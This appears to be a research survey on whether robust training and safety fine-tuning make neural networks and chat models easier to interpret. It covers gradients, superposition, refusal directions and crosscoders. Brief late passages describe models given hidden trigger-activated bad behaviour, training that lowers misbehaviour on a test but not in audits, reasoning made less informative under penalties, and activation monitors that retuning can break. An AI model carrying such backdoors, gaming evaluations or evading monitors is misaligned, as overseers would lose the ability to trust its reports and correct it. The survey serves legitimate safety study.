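The claim that robust networks are easier to read began with plots of input gradients, which show, for each pixel, how fast the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a simplified version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for robust networks they traced edges and other visible parts of the object, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping extreme values.

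The researchers also followed the gradient much further than the training limit. With an ordinary network, the images became noisy versions of the original, while with a robust network they began to look like members of another class. The researchers suggest that people also ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them has to rely on something closer to what people see. They judged all of this by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

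Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the judgment by eye with a number. If $g$ is the gradient of the network's score for its chosen class, the alignment at image $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, g\rangle|}{\|g\|}$$

which is large when the gradient resembles the image. For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, this is also exactly the distance from $x$ to the nearest point where the answer changes. Such a classifier can become more robust at an image of a given overall brightness only if its gradient comes to look more like that image (or its negative).

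Etmann and colleagues tested whether the relationship roughly holds for neural networks, which are not linear. They made networks more robust by penalising large gradients during training, rather than by adversarial training, and attacked 1,000 images per network. Median alignment rose with median robustness across the ImageNet networks. Across 16 networks for handwritten digits, it rose and then levelled off.

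The formula shows why a clear picture can mislead. A network might recognise a digit partly by a missing stroke, and its gradient would then highlight an empty part of the image. Empty pixels have the value zero, so highlighting them increases the bottom of the fraction but adds nothing to the top, which gives the more informative gradient the lower score. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating alignment with interpretability, though they expect the two to go together for most kinds of image.

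A more basic limit is that a gradient describes only very small changes around one image, and models that work differently can have the same gradient there. For example, the models $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ both output 1 and have the same gradient when both inputs are 1. When both inputs are 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −1. Someone who saw only the gradient at the first point could not tell which model multiplies its inputs and which adds them. In the terms used for the other cases, robust training made the gradient more plausible but left it just as incomplete.

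More robustness doesn't always give clearer gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with the direction that would make an image more typical of the data. Under three ways of making networks robust, the visual similarity between the two rose and then fell as robustness increased. The most robust ImageNet networks lost both accuracy and gradient clarity.

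### Features that people can recognise

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the list of numbers in the layer just before a network's final answer. If these numbers recorded what people see in an image, two images with nearly the same numbers should look alike. The researchers took a photograph and adjusted its pixels until its numbers matched those of a second photograph. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the first photograph. With a robust network, it looked like the second, even for kinds of object absent from the training data.

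When the researchers limited how much the pixels could change, they could nearly match the ordinary network's numbers for the second photograph with small changes. The robust network required changes much larger than those it had been trained to resist, so the training limit alone does not explain the effect.

They also adjusted images to make a single number in the layer as large as possible. On the robust network this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs. For a given number, the same pattern appeared whether the search started from noise or from a photograph, and also in the real images where that number was highest. On the ordinary network the results were mostly meaningless.

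Earlier researchers had made attractive pictures from ordinary networks by adding rules about what a natural image looks like. Engstrom and colleagues object that nobody can then tell how much of the picture comes from the network. Their own pictures need no such rules, which makes them better evidence than the gradients. But a recognisable feature is only one part of a decision, and they did not test whether people who saw the features could predict the network's answers or find its mistakes. They also did not interpret the layers that compute the features.

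### Several features in the same neurons

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to explain these findings through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the space of neuron activities. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so 100 features have to overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once, but it makes single neurons hard to interpret because each responds to several unrelated things.

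Attackers may also be able to exploit the overlap. Suppose 100 features each overlap slightly with the feature for "cat", so that activating any of them by 0.1 adds 0.005 to "cat". An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.1 adds 0.5. If attacks work this way, resisting them should require less overlap, which should also make the network easier to interpret.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron, and features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network they examined as in its robust counterpart. In real networks they could measure superposition only indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active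 features at a time. This should be easier when there is less superposition. The autoencoders rebuilt activity more accurately for more robust versions of ResNet18, an image network trained on ImageNet. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but they could not check by changing superposition directly in a real network.

Adversarial training might reduce superposition by removing fragile features, as it did in the classifier with one strong input. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones at all four sparsity levels tested, including two at which ordinary training dropped none. The setup nearly guaranteed this result. With the paper's settings, a typical disturbance could be more than four times as large as the largest value a weak feature took,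 so no network could have preserved those features under attack. Elimadi leaves open whether real networks become more interpretable.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that the effect can go the other way. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features in a way that gives less weight to rare ones. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of all activity, the effective number of features is

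$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Four equally active features give $F = 4$. If one of the four accounts for 97 percent of the activity and the others for 1 percent each, $F$ is about 1.2.

Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in networks that had only two classes to tell apart, sometimes doubling it. With ten classes, the number usually fell, by up to 60 percent. Wide networks gained features even with ten classes, and very narrow ones lost them even with two. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and prunes features when it doesn't. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the ResNet-18 networks that Gorton and Lewis studied may have had little spare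 capacity. The two studies also used different measures, and Bereska and colleagues report several patterns that their account does not explain.

In the CIFAR-10 network, the late layers gained the most features, and these are the layers where Engstrom and colleagues found recognisable ones. This contradicts the idea that robust networks are easier to read because they contain fewer features. Bereska and colleagues suggest two possibilities. Robust training may replace unrecognisable features with a larger number of recognisable ones, which would raise both plausibility and size, or only networks forced to prune may become more readable. They had no measure of interpretability that could decide between the two.

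Superposition and vulnerability to attack are also less closely linked than the title of Gorton and Lewis's paper implies. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that overlap between features is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. In a small artificial task, all 1,000 attacks failed once the network had a separate dimension for every class. In image networks trained on CIFAR-10, the overlap between classes correlated with how an attack affected the scores of classes it was not aimed at. The correlation was 0.89 when the network had to represent the ten classes in two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. An image network may therefore stay vulnerable after its overlap is removed, and a network may become robust without losing its overlap.

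### Small trees that are also robust

A person can read all of a small decision tree, so such trees avoid most of these measurement problems. But trees are not naturally robust, because a tiny change in the feature tested first can send a case down a completely different branch. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) asked what the data must look like for a model to be accurate, robust and small at the same time.

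One natural condition is that the data are $r$-separated, meaning that any two cases with different labels differ by at least $2r$ in some input. With $d$ inputs, each between −1 and 1, some tree of depth at most $6d/r$ then classifies every training case correctly. But such a tree can be very large. Suppose every input is −1 or 1 and the label depends on whether the number of −1s is odd or even. These data are as well separated as possible, yet Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a tree with accuracy $0.5+a$ needs at least $a \cdot 2^d$ nodes. With 20 inputs, a tree needs more than 100,000 nodes to reach 60 percent accuracy.

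A small model requires a stronger condition, linear separation with a margin. This means that some weights $w_i$, whose absolute values add up to 1, make the weighted sum of the inputs at least $\gamma$ for every positive case and at most $-\gamma$ for every negative one. Some test on a single input is then always better than guessing. A standard learning algorithm can combine such tests into a tree whose size does not depend on the number of inputs, but the tree may not be robust.

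For robustness, the researchers turn to risk scores, a kind of scoring system that gives points for each condition a case meets. They prove that a score with error at most $\beta$ needs a number of conditions proportional to at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{1}{\beta}$$

and that it can withstand changes of up to $\gamma/2$ in every input, with the same kind of bound on its size. The proof relies on a monotone constraint. Every condition has the form "this input is at least so much" and earns positive points, so the worst an attacker can do to a positive case is to lower all its inputs by the full amount. The algorithm shifts the training cases in this way before it learns from them. If the score is right about a shifted case, no smaller disturbance can make it wrong.

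The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the margin, $\gamma$. Moshkovitz and colleagues first had to remove cases from their 13 datasets to make them linearly separable. The share removed ranged from almost none to 35 percent (for COMPAS). The remaining margin was 0.33 in one bank-marketing dataset, so $1/\gamma^2$ is about 9. In the Adult income data it was 0.001, which makes $1/\gamma^2$ a million and the guarantee useless in practice.

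The risk scores were still short on the full datasets. For Adult, they averaged 6 conditions and were 81 percent accurate, while an ordinary tree had 414 tests and was 83 percent accurate. Some scores were short because they had learned little. Those for a diabetes dataset averaged 2.1 conditions and were 65 percent accurate, the same as a model would get by giving everyone the more common answer.

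The same experiments include a learner of robust trees that Chen and colleagues published in 2019. Unlike FairOCT, both learners here could choose among several depth limits, so the constraint was free to change the size. The table shows the seven datasets that have inputs other than yes-or-no ones. Robustness is the average smallest change that alters a correct answer, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1:

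| Dataset | Tests, ordinary tree | Tests, robust tree | Accuracy, ordinary and robust | Robustness, ordinary and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (second version) | 30.0 | 30.7 | 91% and 90% | 0.12 and 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 15.2 | 7.4 | 94% and 94% | 0.23 and 0.29 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 | 27.9 | 74% and 73% | 0.08 and 0.08 |
| Heart disease | 20.3 | 13.6 | 76% and 79% | 0.23 and 0.31 |
| Ionosphere | 11.3 | 8.6 | 89% and 92% | 0.15 and 0.25 |
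| Mammography | 27.4 | 12.4 | 79% and 79% | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Spam | 153.9 | 72.3 | 92% and 87% | 0.00 and 0.04 |

The robust trees were smaller on six of the seven datasets and lost more than a percentage point of accuracy only on spam. Ordinary trees often fit noise by using tests that separate nearly identical cases, and these tests don't help a learner that has to withstand small changes.

The other six datasets have only yes-or-no inputs, so any test has its cut-off halfway between 0 and 1, and both kinds of tree had the same robustness of 0.5. The robust learner still produced smaller trees on five of the six, and a tree about twice as large on the sixth. The two programs' trees therefore differ in size for reasons unrelated to any gain in robustness, and those reasons probably account for some of the reduction in the table.

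## Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests

A reader can gauge the readability of a small decision tree by counting its tests. Counting parameters can't show whether training a chat model to refuse dangerous requests changes its readability, because the model has the same billions of weights before and after. It is more useful to ask whether earlier explanations of the model still hold after the training, and how much a reader has to add to them.

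Several groups have compared a model with its tuned version, so the evidence is more direct than in most of the other cases. But they compared the models' internal activity and did not test whether people understood one version better than the other.

### What there is to read in a language model

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) and adding it to the text. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, its internal activity, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. In GPT-2 Medium, an early and fairly small model, the list has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Because of superposition, a single number rarely means anything on its own, so researchers look for directions, which are fixed combinations of the numbers.

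The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. If $h(x)$ is the activity at some layer for prompt $x$, the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones is

$$r = \text{mean of } h(x) \text{ over harmful prompts} - \text{mean of } h(x) \text{ over harmless prompts}$$

A new prompt's score is the dot product $h(x) \cdot r$. Suppose the activity has only two numbers, which average (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then $r$, the difference between these averages, is (2, 0). The average harmful prompt scores 6, the average harmless one scores 2, and a new prompt with activity (2.5, 4) scores 5.

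Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also used on the robust image networks, find thousands of directions at once, without anyone labelling the prompts. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the standard form, where $x$ is the activity, $f$ the much longer list of features and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

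Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. The full set of features is a dictionary for that layer.

These dictionaries can be enormous. The one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has 2.1 million features for a single layer of GPT-4o, but only 64 are active on any token. A person might follow one case but could never read the whole dictionary, as with a large decision tree.

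### What safety fine-tuning does

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides the training of a chat model into three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge collection of text, producing the base model. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning trains it to favour answers that people judge safe, which includes declining harmful requests.

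Like a later edit, safety fine-tuning starts from a working model, but an algorithm adjusts the weights to fit examples of good behaviour, and nobody chooses which ones to change. The enforcement is soft, since the tuned model may still answer some requests it should refuse.

The plainest method trains the model on preferred answers. Unlearning also lowers the probability of the answers people rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on pairs of answers. Let $P$ be the tuned model's probability for the preferred answer divided by the original model's, and let $N$ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. DPO minimises

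$$-\log \sigma(\beta \log P - \beta \log N), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At the start, $P$ and $N$ are both 1, so the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the answers, so many different internal changes could produce the same reduction.

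### How a model stopped producing insults

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined one such change in GPT-2 Medium. They first used 561,808 comments to train a simple classifier to recognise toxic ones from the model's activity. The classifier was 94 percent accurate and gave them a direction for toxicity. They then searched the model's weights for vectors that pointed the same way.

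Each layer of GPT-2 Medium contains 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a vector that it adds to the layer's output when it is active. Lee and colleagues collected 128 vectors that pointed towards toxicity. Many were easy to label from the words they made more likely. One promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and others promoted swear words.

They then tuned the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic vectors had barely changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

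The toxic vectors had become less active because small changes in many earlier neurons had shifted the activity reaching them. Most of those neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron outputs a small negative number instead of zero, so it still adds a small, reversed copy of its vector. As an invented example, suppose 2,000 neurons each output −0.05, and tuning moves each of their vectors by −0.01 along some direction. Each neuron then contributes an extra 0.0005 along that direction, and together they shift the activity by 1.

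Labels assigned to the 128 vectors before the tuning would still apply afterward, but they would no longer explain how the model behaves, because they would show which vectors promote insults without showing why the model seldom uses them. The tuning's effect can be described briefly as a fairly consistent shift away from the toxic vectors, but tracing that shift to the weights that cause it would require a very long explanation.

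Lee and colleagues compare this with a 2023 study by Jain and others, in which fine-tuning on artificial tasks added "wrappers" in the late layers. They suspect the difference comes from a penalty, common in alignment training, for diverging from the original model. The penalty discourages any large change in one place, so the training makes small changes everywhere. If they are right, the penalty that preserves the model's other abilities also makes the constraint harder to locate. However, GPT-2 Medium is not a chat model, and continuing a sentence politely is simpler than deciding which requests to refuse.

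### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

Jain and colleagues studied refusal more directly, and their results suggest that what safety training adds is easier to isolate. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with the material to apply it to. Neither part is unsafe alone, but some combinations are, such as "design" with "bomb" rather than "bicycle". They tuned the models to output a single "null" token for unsafe combinations and to follow all other instructions as before.

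They measured whether the tuned models separated the two kinds of input by comparing distances. If $a(x)$ is an input's average activity in a layer, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_U$ are the averages for safe and unsafe inputs, the measure is

$$\tau(x) = \|a(x) - \mu_U\| - \|a(x) - \mu_S\|$$

The measure is positive for an input closer to the safe average and negative for one closer to the unsafe average. Tuning produced two clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers, and the methods that made the models safer also moved the clusters further apart.

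To find the cause, the researchers looked at how the weights had changed. If $W$ is a layer's weight matrix before safety fine-tuning and $\Delta W$ is the change, the tuned layer computes

$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

The second term is easy to separate from the first because it points in directions nearly at right angles to those the old layer used, and because it is close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. A reader who understood the old layer could therefore keep that explanation for ordinary requests and add one term for unsafe ones. The term also seems simple, since one direction accounted for nearly 62 percent of the variation among unsafe inputs, compared with 12 percent among safe ones.

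The researchers checked this by scaling $\Delta W$ up and down. The separation between safe and unsafe inputs grew with the scale, while performance on safe inputs stayed about the same.

But the added term, $\Delta W$, responds to the activity a request produces inside the model, which may not reflect whether the request is harmful. Harmful requests that got past the training produced activity much like that of safe requests, and $\Delta W$ hardly affected them. Someone who interpreted $\Delta W$ correctly would know what happens once the model treats a request as unsafe, but not which harmful requests it will treat as safe.

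Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, two open models from Meta, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. They compared the base models with their chat versions, which had also learned to follow instructions, so safety fine-tuning may account for only part of the difference. They analyzed the weights in detail only for the last two blocks of layers.

### From one refusal direction to several

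*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) claims that a difference of averages like $r$ is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in each chat model tested. For example, adding it to the models' activity made them refuse harmless instructions. If refusal really depended on one direction, anyone could read the constraint as a single number per prompt.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that the direction was not unique. Instead of subtracting averages, they used an optimisation program to search for directions that controlled refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. If $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are directions at right angles to each other, the cone contains every combination

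$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n \quad \text{with all } \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and at least one above } 0$$

Every direction in the cone controls refusal, but this alone doesn't prove that there are several mechanisms, because later layers could combine the directions into one signal. Even two directions at right angles in one layer can affect each other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the activity along one direction left the activity along the other unchanged in later layers too, and several refusal directions passed this stricter test.

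The new directions also had fewer side effects than the difference of averages. Intervening on the averaged direction lowered the models' scores on a test of truthful answers, and using the new directions instead reduced that loss by 40 percent on average. The averaged direction had apparently mixed refusal with something else, so labeling it simply "refusal" would have been slightly wrong.

*Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the user's instruction and the second at the tokens just after it. A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, and someone monitoring only the refusal direction would miss that representation.

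By 2026, researchers had found a structure consistent with both a single refusal direction and many. Chat models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question omits necessary information or assumes the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Safety refusals were more similar to each other than to refusals for missing information.

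Yet pushing the activity along almost any of the 11 directions had the same effect. The researchers used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. At full strength, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. The directions differed mainly in what the model wrote. With the direction for questions about human experience, it reminded the user that it is not a person, while with the one for incomplete requests, it briefly expressed confusion.

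The match was weaker elsewhere. In Qwen 7B, pushing along the direction for incomplete requests left refusals at 50 percent, the same as with no push. When nearly every answer is a refusal, the directions also have little room to differ, although Joad and colleagues report the same general pattern with weaker pushes.

In a sparse autoencoder, the 11 kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, which may explain why such different directions act alike. Each kind also had features for its own style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. The directions seem to be different mixtures of these features. Understanding refusal therefore requires learning more than one direction, but much less than 11 unrelated mechanisms. Some shared features were hard to label because they seemed to be about harm in one set of prompts and about the model's limitations in another.

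Being able to control a behaviour is also weak evidence of having explained it. Barez, Wu and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an intervention can work by changing several features at once or through a route the model does not normally use. A direction found on one kind of prompt may also fail on another. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reviews studies that tried to locate safety in particular weights. These studies found weights that seemed essential to safe behaviour, but holding those weights fixed during later training did not reliably keep the model safe.

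### Whether a dictionary of the base model still works

If safety fine-tuning adds only a little to a model, a dictionary of the base model's features should still describe the tuned model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports a test of this on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from autoencoders trained on the base model increased the text-prediction loss by 0.8631 in the base model and by 0.8860 in the chat model.

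The dictionary was therefore only about 3 percent worse on the chat model, but it was a rough description of both models. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.86 means the model typically gave the correct next token less than half its former probability. The test also used ordinary web text, on which there is little reason to expect a chat model to behave differently. A dictionary could therefore do well on the test and still miss how the model processes dangerous requests.

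Researchers still apply feature dictionaries trained on a base model to its tuned versions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model to analyse conversations with tuned versions. Barez and colleagues describe how this helps trace bad behaviour. Researchers run the same prompts through both models, look for features that are more active after tuning, and test whether changing those features changes the behaviour.

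The method can miss features that only the tuned model has, because a dictionary learned from the base model has no entries for them. Such features can appear only as reconstruction error or as unusual activity in existing features.

Retraining the dictionary on the tuned model could reveal features that the tuning added, but a feature might also look new only because the training text had changed. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Bricken and others for telling these cases apart. It starts with a dictionary of the base model and continues training it in two orders, one changing the text first and the other changing the model first. Only features that appear when both have changed are likely to come from the tuning.

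### Counting the new features

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Each feature $j$ has one level of activity $f_j$ for a given text, but a separate direction $d_j$ in each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

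If the base direction has zero length, the base model does not use that feature, which suggests that tuning introduced it. The researchers scored each feature from 0 to 1 by comparing the lengths of its two directions. A score of 0.5 means equal lengths, and they called a feature chat-only if it scored at least 0.9. A feature with length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores 0.95, so it counts as chat-only even though the base model uses it slightly.

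With the original training method, the crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features among 73,728, but most were artefacts. The method penalises each feature by its activity times the combined length of its two directions, which can create false chat-only features. The penalty can shrink a short base direction to nothing even though the base model uses the feature a little. It can also split a shared feature into a base-only feature and a chat-only one. A shared feature with activity 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. The split pair, each with activity 1 and a single direction of length 1, has the same total penalty, so training does not favour the shared version, even though a reader would want it.

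Minder and colleagues tested for both problems by checking how well each supposedly new feature explained the base model's activity. They also trained a second crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths. One shared feature then uses up less of the limit than two separate ones. The table shows both methods on five pairs of models. A chat-only feature counts as false if it was more than 60 percent as present in the original model as in the tuned one:

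| Tuned model | "New" features, original method | Share false | "New" features, second method | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In Gemma's chat version, the better method found 134 chat-only features and 62,373 shared ones, so about 0.2% were new. Only some of the 134 concerned refusal, because the comparison covers everything that chat training changed. The medical and reasoning models, which are already tuned models trained further on one subject, had no chat-only features. Safety fine-tuning is also a late and fairly narrow stage of training, so it might add very few features by itself, but Minder and colleagues did not test it separately.

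The number of new features also depends on the cutoff. Of the 3,176 features whose directions were longest in the chat model relative to the base model, 301 were less than 20 percent as present in the base model, and 2,035 were less than 60 percent as present. Even 2,035 is under 3 percent of the dictionary. But many features are between new and shared, and a reader who knew the base model would have to relearn how the chat model uses them.

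The new features were mostly easy to understand. One responded to false statements by the user and another to questions about the model's own feelings. Several concerned refusal, including one that was active on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes about groups of people. When the researchers artificially activated the harmful-instructions feature while asking how to make cheese, the model first said that it could not give instructions for something so complex, but then gave some general information.

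About 40 percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Anyone who skipped these markers as formatting would miss much of what the tuning added.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Minder and colleagues then measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the features explained. They added features to the base model's activity in the middle layer, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared its predictions with the real chat model's. Using the whole dictionary closed 78 percent of the gap in predictions for the first nine tokens they measured, but only 59 percent over full responses. Of the 3,176 top-ranked features, the half most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the early gap, and the other half closed 6 percent.

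A fairly small group of features therefore explains much of how a response begins, which is often where a chat model declines or starts to help, but explains less of the rest. Over full responses, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the activity it captured, so understanding every feature would still give an incomplete account.

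Researchers also have no sure way to tell which features are new. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature learned during tuning from an old one that the tuned model uses on different occasions. Barez and colleagues add that tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which makes an old feature look new. They advise treating any feature that appears exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. Most of these errors would inflate the count of new features, which strengthens the case that tuning adds few of them. This does not address the behaviour that the dictionary fails to capture.

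### A thin layer or two mechanisms

These results could mean that tuning makes a small, interpretable change to a model and leaves the rest the same. The small number of chat-only features supports this reading, as does Jain and colleagues' finding that the change in weights hardly affects safe inputs. Joad and colleagues also cite work by Kissane and others, which found that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions transfer between base and tuned models. Tuning may therefore mostly strengthen refusal behavior that the base model already has.

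The other reading is that tuning leaves two overlapping mechanisms to explain. The vectors that promoted insults in GPT-2 were still present after training, and their influence depended on a shift spread over thousands of neurons. To predict what the tuned model will write, a reader has to know what the old mechanism would produce, when the new one overrides it, and how completely. The thyroid rule base also kept its old rules in place under their exceptions, but each exception stated its conditions. In a tuned language model, nobody has written down the conditions for overriding the old mechanism, and they don't always match what the developers intended.

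On the evidence, the first reading better describes what tuning adds. The second is more accurate for predicting whether a chat model will refuse an unusual request, because that depends on where the layer stops working. Neither reading supports the claim that tuning made a readable model unreadable. The base dictionary was already a rough description of the base model, and it was only slightly rougher for the tuned one.

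This evidence comes from small open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion weights, and often from a single layer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to interpret much larger ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, and that the company's interpretability team is turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. If researchers can't fully explain a large model before tuning, they can't say exactly how much more there is to explain afterward.

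### Training that improves only the test results

The situations in which safety training fails also matter to people who judge a model only by its behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that training a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a safety test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. Such training makes the model look better understood than it is, because a good score is no longer much evidence of how the model behaves in other situations. The report calls this training risky for that reason.

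Other training generalized better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped in situations unlike the training examples. Still, Lindsey's update says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

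Reading the training examples is not enough to tell what a model has learned either. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have found that penalising the content of that reasoning can make it less informative.

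### Classifiers around the model

A company can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate program that labels each request or draft answer as acceptable or unacceptable and blocks the unacceptable ones. WildGuard, which Joad and colleagues used to count refusals, is one such classifier. As with a shield and its controller, a reader has to consider the classifier and the chat model together to know what the system will do.

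Engineers can often write a shield as a tree, but a text classifier is usually a neural network trained on examples, so it adds a second model that nobody can read. But its output is a single label, and testers can study its mistakes without running the chat model. When fine-tuning and a classifier both guard against the same request, a refusal may come from either, and the user may not be able to tell which.

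Some filters read the chat model's internal activity instead of its text. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on models deliberately given a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger in the prompt set off. The researchers found a direction in the models' activations by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. A prompt's score along that direction identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99. A single direction is about as simple as a filter can be, but it doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour.

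According to Lindsey's update, Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Unlike a text classifier, a filter of this kind depends on the model's internal activity. If further tuning rotates the directions it reads, its scores may no longer mean the same thing, so engineers would have to check it again after each round of training.
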